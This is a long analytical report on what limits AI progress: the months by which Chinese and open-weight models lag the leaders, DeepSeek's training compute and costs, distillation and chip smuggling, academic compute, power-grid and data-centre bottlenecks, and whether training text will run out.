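Another comparison is between open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the best models of any kind. Many of the best open models come from China. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI found the last date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open model. The lag averaged four months. This test favors open models, because one counts as having caught up if it scores higher in just 5% of random resamplings of the benchmark scores. Requiring a higher score outright raises the average lag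 to six months.

Open models also tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because developers tune them for the public ones. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind American models, while the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put it about eight months behind. CAISI found that V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored about 96% on a public set of maths problems, but on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 78%. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models*, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

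*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested models' hacking skills with 70 short tasks (five attempts at each) and simulated attacks on whole networks. On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months before it. On a 32-step network attack, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse on the network attack, falling below a seven-month-old model that wasn't at the frontier. The institute had few simulated networks to test on, and none had active defenders. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, which probably made them look slightly weaker than they are.

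More recent results are similar. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was about six months behind overall and four months behind on cyber tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists lags of about seven months on a furniture-assembly test in September and six to seven months on cyber tasks in October.

| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models since 2023 | 7 months on average |
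| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | about 8 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Open models, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | about 6 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6 to 7 months |

A lag measured in months can hide a large difference in ability. In July 2026 Moonshot AI, a Chinese startup with roughly 300 employees, released Kimi K3, which early testers rated about as good as Anthropic's Opus 4.8. UK AISI and CAISI then tested whether it could turn 41 known flaws in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. The leading American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

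### DeepSeek

DeepSeek is the best-known developer with few chips. According to its technical report for V3, released in December 2024, training took 2.788 million H800 GPU hours on a cluster of 2,048 chips. That would cost $5.576 million at $2 per GPU hour. Many commentators compared that sum with the billions American companies were spending and concluded that frontier AI had become cheap.

The $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for V3 covers only the final training run. DeepSeek states in its report that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries and the price of the cluster, which would be about $61 million at $30,000 a chip. If the final run took 12% to 23% of DeepSeek's research compute budget, as final runs did at Z.ai and MiniMax, the compute behind V3 cost between $24 million and $46 million. That is still far less than the roughly $5 billion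 OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024.

DeepSeek trained V3 efficiently. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP (6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²)). Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier, uses all its parameters for every token and needed about eleven times as many chip hours. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, compressed what the model stores about earlier tokens to save memory, and scheduled the chips to compute while they exchanged data, which helped make up for the H800's slow links.

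DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a July 2024 interview that bans on advanced chips were holding the company back and that money had never been a problem. He also estimated that the best Chinese labs needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result, because their methods and data were worse.

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for V3 and later models. Those for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative.

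| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 133 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | not available |

Between V3 and V3.2, DeepSeek's training compute rose by about a quarter and its score rose by 13 points. Most of that gain must have come from better methods, especially training the model to reason before answering. This is some of the best evidence that a lab can make rapid progress without much larger training runs, although nobody outside DeepSeek knows how much compute went into the experiments.

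V4 Pro took nearly three times as much compute as V3 but only about a seventh as much as GPT-5, the model CAISI thought it matched. GPT-5 was eight and a half months old when V4 Pro came out in April 2026. To save that much compute in that time, methods would have to become about 15 times as efficient each year, which is near the top of the estimates from late 2025. V4 Pro is therefore impressive, but DeepSeek could have built it with methods no better than those American labs had by then.

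### The lag that a tenfold shortage should cause

Suppose a Chinese lab always has a tenth of an American lab's training compute and equally good methods. The American lab's effective compute grows by a factor of *G* each year. The Chinese lab then reaches any given level of effective compute

ln 10 ÷ ln *G* years

after the American one. If compute grows 5× a year and methods improve 3× a year, *G* is 15 and the lag is about ten months. If methods improve 10× a year, *G* is 50 and the lag is about seven months.

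| Compute gap | Lag if *G* = 15 | Lag if *G* = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 5 months | 3 months |
| 10× | 10 months | 7 months |
| 30× | 15 months | 10 months |
| 100× | 20 months | 14 months |

Most measured lags are between four and eight months, which is about what a tenfold shortage of chips should cause, or somewhat shorter. The leaders' compute grows so fast that a lab can be only seven months behind and still need ten times as many chips to catch up, so a short lag doesn't prove that compute hardly matters.

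However, the lag would look much the same if compute didn't matter and new ideas took seven months to spread from American labs to Chinese ones, so its size doesn't show which explanation is right.

The blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that these lags all measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. The follower may need longer than that to reach the leader's current level. DeepSeek's training compute grew about 2.2× a year between V3 and V4 Pro. If a lab's compute grew at that rate and its methods also improved 3× a year, it would need about 15 months to make the progress the leader made in ten.

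### Copying, renting and smuggling

Chinese labs can shorten the lag by training on the outputs of better models, which is usually called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens this way. About 4 billion are enough to transfer much of the reasoning ability of DeepSeek's R1 to a smaller model. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs scored 94% on a maths benchmark where R1 scored 97%, and 62% on difficult science questions where R1 scored 72%.

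Epoch AI's Anson Ho guesses that distillation reduces the compute a lab needs several-fold, but not tenfold. Distillation alone probably can't explain Kimi K3's results. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, thinks that explanation is impossible, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*.

Labs can also copy ideas. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several other labs built their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, though its figure for o1 is a rough guess. A lab that knows an approach works can skip many of the failed experiments the first lab had to run. American labs copy Chinese ideas too, but labs that are behind benefit more, mainly because they have more left to copy.

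Renting and smuggling complicate the experiment in a different way, because they gave Chinese labs more chips than the controls were meant to allow. The White House said that Moonshot had used Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which it cannot legally buy, at a site in Thailand. The Business Times reports allegations that a Singapore company, Megaspeed, smuggled Nvidia chips into China. If a lab did well partly because it had secret access to good chips, its success is evidence that chips matter.

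The shortage may also affect what Chinese labs can sell more than what they can build. Anika Somaia of Google DeepMind argues that a small lab with good research taste can train a frontier model with much less compute, even if it can't afford to serve one to customers. Moonshot has reportedly discussed renting 8,000 or more Blackwell chips in Europe to serve its customers.

### How to tell whether compute matters

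Evidence from China gives Somaia's argument some support. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent can afford far more chips than DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai, yet the three smaller companies have built several of the best Chinese models. But the larger companies need many of their chips for other products, so their advantage in AI research may be smaller than it looks.

No Chinese lab has led Epoch AI's index since 2023. If good ideas could fully replace chips, one of these labs should have led at least briefly. But the lag may also partly reflect a gap in talent. American labs probably have the best researchers, and junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

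The November 2026 rule could be a better test, because it should change the supply of chips without immediately changing who works at each lab. If it widens the compute gap from 10× to 30×, the formula predicts that the lag will grow by three to five months. The effect would appear only as labs release models trained after the rule. If the lag stays the same even though Chinese labs have clearly lost access to chips, that would be strong evidence that compute matters less than most American labs believe. If American labs block distillation at the same time, that would also lengthen the lag, making it hard to isolate the effect of the rule.

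The evidence so far suggests that compute matters a great deal, but that a lab following the leaders can get by with much less of it. Ho reaches a similar conclusion. It's harder to say how well a lab with few chips would do if it had nobody to follow.

### University researchers

University researchers have far fewer chips than Chinese companies. For "$100K or 100 Days" (2024), Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues at Brown University surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions. Only about 10% had access to H100s, and two thirds rated their satisfaction with computing resources three out of five or lower. A group with eight H800s would need about 40 years to repeat DeepSeek's V3 training run.

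Universities have largely stopped trying to build the largest models. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found in "The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research" (2023) that companies built 96% of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010. In "The Compute Divide in Machine Learning" (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues found that purely academic teams had become less common in research that needs a lot of compute, especially work on large general-purpose models, and that academics were increasingly studying and adapting models that companies had released. Besiroglu's team worried that universities would therefore scrutinise large models less.

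Some academics have bigger problems than a lack of compute. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology surveyed more than 400 AI researchers in universities and companies for "The Main Resource Is the Human" (2023). More of them said their choice of projects was limited by a lack of talented people than by a lack of compute. The survey was published only five months after ChatGPT's release, and researchers who had already given up on training large models might not have counted those models as projects.

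Khandelwal's team at Brown also found that academics can do more with few chips than they often assume. The original developers of Pythia-1B, a small language model, trained it on 64 GPUs in three days. The team found that a university group could train the same model on four GPUs in 18 days by choosing efficient settings, using less than half as much chip time.

Academics can get much further by starting from a company's model. In early 2025 a team led by Stanford researchers built s1, a reasoning model that beat an early version of o1 on competition maths. They started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, which had taken about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, slightly more than DeepSeek V3. They then trained it on 1,000 examples with reasoning written by Google's Gemini. This extra training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s and would have cost about $14 at $2 an hour per chip.

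## Does electricity become the limit once there are enough chips?

A shortage of electricity already delays some data centres, and it may delay more once new chip factories open in 2028. AI companies can easily afford the power, but they often have to wait years for it because connecting to the grid can take much longer than building the data centre.

### Why companies measure data centres in gigawatts

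A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, and Epoch AI multiplies a chip's rated power by 2.5 to allow for servers, networking, cooling and other equipment. A one-gigawatt site can therefore run about 570,000 H100s. By the same method, all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW.

A site's electricity supply usually stays the same for years while its owner replaces the chips. AI hardware has become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, so an owner who can't get more electricity could still nearly double a site's computing power by replacing two-year-old chips with new ones. Electricity therefore limits computing power less than it seems to, though this workaround takes a lot of new chips.

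Data centres, including those that do no AI work, used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, or 55 GW on average, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* from the International Energy Agency (IEA). The IEA expects them to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, or 108 GW on average, which would be about 3% of the world's electricity. In the United States, data centres used about 4.4% of the country's electricity in 2023, and *Quantifying the hosting capacity value of workload flexibility for AI data centers* (2026) cites a projection of 6.7% to 12% by 2028.

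The IEA expects electricity consumption at AI-focused data centres to triple between 2025 and 2030, which is about 25% growth a year. If chips also become 40% more efficient each year, computing power would grow about 1.75× a year. This is probably an underestimate, because the same calculation for 2025, when consumption at these sites rose 50%, gives 2.1×, while the world's stock of AI compute actually tripled. The calculation still suggests that growth will slow markedly. The IEA attributes the slowdown to bottlenecks in chips and finance as well as electricity.

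In the Epoch AI guide *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) instead extends the recent trend and projects 100 GW by 2030 for American AI data centres alone. That is nearly as much as the IEA expects all the world's data centres combined to use. Data centres seldom draw their full rated power, which may explain part of the difference, but the IEA is clearly forecasting much slower growth.

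### What has to be ready before the chips can run

To run its chips, a data centre needs a power plant to generate electricity, lines to carry it to the site, and transformers to lower its voltage. It also needs a cooling system, which in modern sites pumps liquid through metal plates that absorb heat from the servers. Large energy projects often need permits from several agencies, and the reviews can take years.

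The table's figures for sites and transmission work come from *Flexibility-Aware Framework for Efficient Planner-Initiated Siting of Data Center* (2026), and its transformer figures come from NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy*. The turbine figure comes from *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026). The wait in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market, comes from CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, and the wait for power plants comes from Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026).

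| What has to be ready | Reported delay |
|---|---|
| Data-centre site | about 2 years |
| Transformers | 4–5 years, up from 2–2.5 |
| Grid connection for a power plant | 55 months (US median, 2023) |
| Gas turbines | 4–7 years |
| Electricity supply in Northern Virginia | up to 7 years |
| Major substation or transmission work | 5–10 years |

Not every project faces all of these delays. A developer that finds a site with spare grid capacity can avoid the longest ones. *Minimizing Grid Interconnection Capacity Requirements for AI Data Centers* (2026) cites an estimate that connection delays could affect about 20% of the data-centre capacity planned worldwide through 2030.

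Works in Progress argues that America has enough electricity for its data centres and that the difficulty is connecting them to the grid. Before a grid operator connects a large project, it simulates power flows at peak demand to see which equipment would overload. The utility then has to upgrade that equipment. Developers have withdrawn 72% of the requests they made since 2000. Some had no customers yet, and others had applied at several sites for one project. Operators generally take requests in order of arrival, so when a project drops out, the operator may have to redo its studies of the projects behind it.

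As of October 2025, developers had asked to connect data centres needing 143.5 GW to the main Texas grid, where the highest demand ever was 85.9 GW. Much of that data-centre capacity will never be built. Like duplicate orders for chips, the requests are a better sign of how worried developers are about getting power than of how much they will use.

### Too few chips or too little power

In late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he had chips he couldn't plug in. He was short of "warm shells", empty data-centre buildings with power and other essentials in place, Tom's Hardware reported. DIGITIMES made a similar case about the whole industry in June 2026, in *Power, not chips, is now the binding constraint for AI data centers*. But a month earlier Ivan Chiam of SemiAnalysis had told the Economist, in an article carried by Hindustan Times, that there were too few chips for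 the data centres under construction.

The dates don't explain the disagreement, since Chiam's remark falls between the other two. Nadella's problem may have been partly Microsoft's own doing. SemiAnalysis describes Microsoft building the world's largest data centres for OpenAI in 2023 and 2024, followed by a "Big Pause". A company that slows construction while chips keep arriving will run out of places to put them.

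Whether electricity becomes the limit depends largely on the region. Fortune (2025) reported that Rui Ma, founder of the media company Tech Buzz China, toured China's AI hubs in 2025 and found that people there considered energy a "solved problem". According to Ma's figures, China added 429 GW of generating capacity in a year when the United States added 51 GW. Chinese developers are short of good chips, while a developer in Northern Virginia may have the chips but wait years for electricity.

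The two accounts also concern different stages of construction. Chiam was discussing buildings already going up, whose developers had presumably arranged a power supply before they started. DIGITIMES mostly covered how future sites would get power. Chips could easily limit what opens in 2026 while power limits what companies can plan for 2029.

Old chips were still in use in 2026, which suggests that chips were scarcer than power. A company with plenty of chips but too little power would unplug its H100s and give their electricity to newer chips. DIGITIMES reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin system produces ten times as many tokens per megawatt as a Blackwell system, and Blackwell is itself newer than the H100. Yet in November 2026 customers were renewing leases on H100s and similar chips at up to twice the original price. The high rents alone don't show that chips were the scarcer of the two,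 because a rented chip comes with its power and cooling, and a shortage of any of these would raise its rent. Some old chips may also have stayed in use because their buildings couldn't cool the new servers.

Electricity could become a tighter limit than chips in 2028. Chip factories due to open that year will raise supply, but an electrical transformer ordered in mid-2026 with a four- to five-year wait won't arrive until 2030 or 2031. NYU DRI reports that nearly half of the 12 GW of data-centre capacity planned for 2026 had already been delayed or cancelled, which it attributes to a lack of power equipment.

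### Price and delay

A one-gigawatt site running at full power all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours of electricity (1,000 megawatts × 8,760 hours). At $60 per megawatt-hour, that costs about $530 million.

Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* estimates that such a site would cost about $30 billion, with $10 billion for the facility and $20 billion for the chips. Spread over five years, that is $6 billion a year. Electricity brings the annual cost to about $6.5 billion, so doubling the price of power would raise the total by 8%.

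All of these inputs are debatable. A building lasts longer than five years, and $60 per megawatt-hour is a round assumption. American households pay about $160, and DIGITIMES reports that electricity from one maker's fuel cells would cost at least $130. It also gives a much higher price for future gigawatt-scale sites, $80 billion to $100 billion. The table changes one input at a time.

| Case | Yearly cost | Added by doubling the power price |
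|---|---|---|
| $30 billion site, power at $60 | $6.5 billion | 8% |
| Facility written off over 20 years | $5.0 billion | 10% |
| Power at $130 | $7.1 billion | 16% |
| $90 billion site | $18.5 billion | 3% |

Delay is far more expensive. If the $20 billion of chips sit in a warehouse, they lose $4 billion of value a year on this schedule, nearly eight times the electricity bill. OpenAI took in roughly $10 billion a year in revenue per gigawatt between 2023 and 2025. At that rate, opening a site one year earlier would bring in enough revenue to cover the extra cost of a doubled power price for 19 years. This somewhat overstates the benefit of opening early, because the company must also cover other costs from that revenue and can't be sure of finding customers for every new gigawatt. Even so, a developer should be willing to pay much more for electricity that arrives sooner.

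### Can the United States add enough power in time?

Ostrovsky's answer is "probably". American power generation has barely grown for decades, but demand has barely grown either, so that record is weak evidence of what suppliers could do if customers wanted more. Electricity costs little compared with chips, so companies that can afford the chips can probably afford the power. Elon Musk's company xAI brought a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days by installing gas turbines.

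Construction is also speeding up. American developers added 53 GW of generating capacity in 2025 and planned to add 86 GW in 2026, according to Wolf Street's *WHOOSH Goes Demand for Electricity. US Power Generation by Source in 2025* (2026). By comparison, Anthropic estimated that the American AI industry would need at least 50 GW by 2028. But over half of the planned capacity is solar, which produces well below its rated power on average and nothing at night. Other customers also want the new electricity, and some of the new plants will only replace old ones.

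CSIS, a Washington think tank, by contrast considers access to electricity the binding constraint on American AI, and says the largest cloud companies can't even power the chips they already have. The weak point in Ostrovsky's argument is the assumption that companies able to pay for power can get it on time. A rich company can outbid others for a turbine, but if turbine factories are fully booked, another buyer has to wait longer. What xAI did with 140 megawatts is therefore poor evidence that the whole industry could do the same with tens of gigawatts.

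RAND's *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* (2026) estimates that reforms to permits, grid connections, transmission and backup generation could make 92 to 297 GW available by 2030. These estimates are uncertain, but the largest potential gain, roughly 65 to 130 GW, appears to come from changes to grid connections. For instance, a new plant could use the spare capacity in an existing plant's connection. RAND gets its total by adding up the ranges for the four kinds of reform, so reaching the upper figure requires all four to go as well as possible. It also warns that faster permits achieve little if projects then wait for a connection.

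Getting enough power in one place is also difficult. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs of 2030 will probably draw 4 to 16 GW. The largest American power plant can generate about 7 GW. Developers could split a run between sites linked by fibre-optic cable, or they could build abroad. Gulf states are offering energy and capital to attract them, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

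### Generating power on site

Many developers have stopped waiting for grid power. When xAI's first Memphis data centre opened in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid, so the company installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines. Works in Progress reports that 62% of data centres are considering off-grid power, but describes off-grid power as a temporary solution because the grid is more reliable and usually cheaper.

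The IEA calculates that a site without a grid connection must install 30% to 70% more generating capacity than it uses, to cover breakdowns and sudden changes in demand. A one-gigawatt site therefore needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of gas generators. At $3.5 billion per gigawatt, an Epoch AI figure quoted in Asterisk, these would cost $4.6 billion to $6 billion, which is still affordable compared with the chips. Getting turbines is harder, because orders rose 70% in 2025. The IEA doubts that on-site gas is necessarily faster at large scale, and expects it to supply only 15 to 27 GW of data-centre power by 2030.

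Suppliers can instead deploy fuel cells, which turn gas into electricity without burning it, within months. Oracle plans to use 2.45 GW of them at one project. DIGITIMES says fuel cells reach 60% efficiency, compared with 31% to 36% for gas turbines. But Bloom Energy, the leading maker, is aiming for only 2 to 5 GW of capacity, so fuel cells can't soon replace turbines everywhere.

The power that AI servers draw can repeatedly swing by more than half their rated capacity within a second, which strains generators. Batteries smooth out these swings, and the IEA expects data centres to have 20 to 25 GW of battery storage by 2030. Most batteries run down after a few hours, so they can cover a short peak in demand but can't replace a power plant.

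### Data centres that switch off at peak times

Grids have to meet the highest demand of the year, so much of their capacity sits idle the rest of the time. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated that the American grid could supply 76 GW to new users if those users cut their yearly consumption by 0.25%, according to Hyperdimensional, an AI policy newsletter. A data centre could do this by shutting down for 22 hours a year or running at half power for 44. In the $30 billion example above, 22 idle hours would waste about $16 million of the $6.5 billion yearly cost.

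That seems a very good trade for anyone who would otherwise wait years. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026) reports experiments in which AI clusters cut their power use while continuing to run production workloads. Grid planners still usually treat a data centre as a customer that needs full power at all times, partly because they have little evidence that it can use less. Ostrovsky points out that data centres would already be cutting their demand if it were easy, and training in particular needs steady power.

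The 76 GW is also a national total, and data centres cluster in a few regions. Spare capacity in another state doesn't help a developer in Northern Virginia if the transmission lines into the region are full. Flexible demand could probably bring many sites online sooner, but some would still need new lines.

### Local opposition

AI companies can afford electricity prices that their neighbours would find expensive. An average American household uses about 29 kilowatt-hours a day, so doubling its rate from 16 cents per kilowatt-hour would add about $1,700 to its yearly bill. A data centre in the same area could pay double and keep expanding. AI companies' willingness to pay high prices helps them get power, but it also gives residents a reason to oppose them.

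It isn't clear how much data centres have raised bills so far. Ostrovsky cites a 2025 study from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that found lower average prices in states where demand had grown, since more customers were sharing the cost of the grid. But in early 2026, wholesale prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76% higher than a year earlier, and an independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centres. Developers could protect other customers by paying for the equipment they need, but that wouldn't fix air pollution. Nitrogen dioxide levels in Memphis neighbourhoods rose sharply after xAI installed its turbines.

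In April 2026, Maine's legislature voted to ban new data centres above 20 megawatts until November 2027. The governor vetoed the bill, but lawmakers in more than ten other states were considering similar measures. Amsterdam has paused new data centres because its grid lacks capacity, according to *From Grid to Chip* (2026), and the utility AEP Ohio has paused new connections for the same reason.

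By one count in the Economist's article, local opposition and lawsuits blocked or delayed $156 billion of American data-centre projects in 2025. At $30 billion to $90 billion per gigawatt, that is about 2 to 5 GW. The count doesn't separate blocked projects from delayed ones, and a developer turned away by one town can often build in another. An American company would lose far more capacity if several large states adopted bans like Maine's at the same time.

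## Does training data become the limit as computing power grows?

A lab with enough chips and electricity still needs enough text to train on. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, model size and training text should grow in equal proportion, so a run with 100 times the compute needs about 10 times the text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) puts the growth of web text at only 3% a year, while pre-training compute grows fourfold each year.

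*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) concludes from such figures that data is "the true limiting factor" in the long run. It treats compute as effectively unlimited, which is hard to reconcile with the shortages of memory chips and electrical transformers. The paper could still be right that text will run out before chips do.

### How much text is there?

The best-known estimate of the stock of public text written by people comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?* They put it at 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They started with Google's index, which they estimated at about 250 billion pages, and multiplied by the average amount of text per page to get 510 trillion tokens. They judged 10% to 40% of this, roughly 50 to 200 trillion tokens, good enough for training. They then multiplied by up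 to five because a developer can train on the same text more than once, so the 300 trillion already includes repetition.

Educating Silicon (2024) separately estimated that a developer could collect 40 to 90 trillion tokens of English text. Training on that text four times would provide 160 to 360 trillion tokens, close to the other estimate, and other languages would add more.

Villalobos and colleagues predicted in 2022 that good text would run out by 2024. They counted only about 10 trillion tokens because they assumed that half of a good training set had to come from books, papers and similar sources. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could work better than those sources, which raised the estimate fivefold. The finding that text can be reused raised it another two- to fivefold. The total amount of text barely grew in those two years, so the usable supply depends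 on training methods.

Private text is a larger reserve. Educating Silicon puts all stored email at about 1,200 trillion tokens and all stored instant messages at 650 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that private messages and closed social media would delay the shortage by about a year and a half, but they doubt that labs will use much of this text. Training on it would violate users' privacy, and it belongs to several rival companies. Hiring people to write isn't practical either, because ten million people typing all day, every day, would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

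### When would one training run use all of it?

With 20 tokens per parameter, the 6*ND* rule says that a run of *C* FLOP needs

√(20*C* ÷ 6)

tokens. Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would call for 41 trillion tokens, and a run of 10²⁸ for about 180 trillion. The full 300 trillion would be enough for 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is 54 times Grok 4's compute. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year from Grok 4's release in July 2025, they get there in about two and a half years.

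The table changes the assumptions.

| Stock (tokens) | Tokens per parameter | Growth of compute | Largest run it allows (FLOP) | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 trillion | 20 | 5× a year | 2.7 × 10²⁸ | around the start of 2028 |
| 100 trillion | 20 | 5× a year | 3 × 10²⁷ | August 2026 |
| 1,000 trillion | 20 | 5× a year | 3 × 10²⁹ | mid-2029 |
| 300 trillion | 100 | 5× a year | 5.4 × 10²⁷ | around the start of 2027 |
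| 300 trillion | 20 | 2.5× a year | 2.7 × 10²⁸ | late 2029 |

Estimates of the stock of training data differ tenfold, but the dates they imply for using it up are less than three years apart. Doubling the stock allows a training run with four times as much compute, but if compute grows fivefold a year, runs reach that size in ten months. Villalobos and colleagues also allow for uncertainty about the growth of compute, and their 80% range for the date is 2026 to 2032.

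The number of tokens per parameter matters about as much. Developers often exceed Chinchilla's ratio to get a model that is cheaper to run. DeepSeek V3 was trained on 400 tokens for each parameter it used at a time, 20 times Chinchilla's ratio. The highest figure Patel and Han give for frontier models is 100 times the ratio. At that level, Grok 4's run would have needed about 410 trillion tokens, more than the whole estimated stock, so the largest runs presumably don't go that far.

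Reinforcement learning makes the stock of web text last longer, because it uses compute without using up text. At the leading labs, post-training now takes about as much compute as pre-training, according to 虎嗅's *一家校园招聘平台，一年多出10亿美元的AI训练生意* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site. If only half of a run's compute goes to pre-training, the stock lasts about five months longer.

DeepSeek V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, 5% of the estimated stock of training data, so developers with modest budgets are far from running out. The labs with the most compute will reach the limit first, and they don't publish the size of their training sets.

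### What happens after the text runs out

A lab that has used all the text can still build a bigger model, and the Chinchilla formula gives a rough estimate of the benefit. Suppose a lab has trained a model with 15 trillion parameters on 300 trillion tokens. Ten times the compute would normally lower its loss by 0.014, but with no more text it would lower the loss by only 0.007. Another tenfold increase would lower it by a further 0.003 instead of 0.010.

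More compute would therefore still help, but less and less. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that enlarging the model without adding training data could eventually bring the same improvement as a hundredfold increase in compute normally would, but progress would then level off. These larger models would also be expensive to run.

### Training on the same text again

The main evidence on repeating training data comes from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues' *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). They trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, varying the amount of text and the number of passes through it. One of the largest was trained on four passes through 44 billion tokens, and its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of a model trained on a single pass through 178 billion.

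They fitted a formula for how much fresh text the repeated text is worth. If a model makes *R* passes after the first through *U* tokens, the effective amount of text is about

*U* + 15*U* × (1 − e^(−*R*/15)).

Training on the same text four times is worth as much as training once on 3.7 times as much text, and 16 passes are worth 10.5 times as much. By this formula, the value never exceeds 16 times the original text, however many passes are made. Developers can also add computer code. When the researchers replaced up to half of the text with Python code, the models did no worse on language tasks.

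The formula overestimates the benefit of heavy repetition. After too many passes, a model starts to memorise its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else, which is called overfitting. Muennighoff's team saw this in models trained for 44 passes, but their formula can't represent it. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, add a penalty for overfitting and find that beyond some point a lab should stop repeating text and use its compute for a larger model. Strong weight decay, a setting that pulls a model's parameters towards zero and makes memorisation harder, reduced the penalty by about 70%.

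### A fixed amount of text and unlimited compute

Kim and colleagues at Stanford asked how good a model could get with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute. They trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens. With ordinary settings, the largest model did worse than one less than half its size, because it overfitted. With up to about 30 times the usual weight decay, loss kept falling as the models grew.

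They did better still by training several models separately and averaging their predictions, which is called ensembling. The table gives the loss that their fitted curves predict for each method with unlimited compute, except for the ordinary method, where it gives the best loss achieved. The last column shows how much text the ordinary method would need to match each loss.

| Method | Best loss | Text the ordinary method would need |
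|---|---|---|
| Ordinary settings | 3.75 | 1× |
| Strong weight decay | 3.43 | 2.3× |
| Strong weight decay and ensembling | 3.17 | 5.2× |

Some of the team's results were measured rather than extrapolated. Five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, used together, matched the ordinary method given 3.75 times as much text. Running five models for every answer would take a lot of computing power, but the team also trained a small model on text written by an ensemble of eight models, and it kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

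Nobody has shown that this works at the scale of frontier models. The largest training set in the main experiments had 1.6 billion tokens, about 1/9,000 as many as DeepSeek V3's. The gains were similar at all four sizes the team tried. The team predicts from its curves that this will continue, but the prediction extrapolates over several orders of magnitude.

In a separate test, researchers gave Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, a model already trained on ordinary text, further training in maths. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens scored slightly higher than one model trained on the full 73 billion. This case is more realistic because labs are more likely to run short of good mathematical text than of text in general.

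The method also uses a great deal of compute. Each of the five models had 7 parameters per token of text, while Chinchilla's ratio is one parameter for every 20 tokens. At 7 parameters per token, a lab with 100 trillion tokens would need models of 700 trillion parameters. Training one such model on the text once would take about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, over 800 times the compute used to train Grok 4, and the method needs many passes by each of several models. Labs could probably get some of the benefit with much less compute. Three models of 300 million parameters together performed better than Kim's team expected a single model of any size to perform.

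### Text written by models

A lab can also have its models write more training text (synthetic data). Models can produce plenty of it. OpenAI's were reportedly writing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. Writing a token takes about a third as much arithmetic as training a model of the same size on it. If the lab keeps only one token in ten, writing the text takes over three times as much arithmetic as training on the tokens it keeps.

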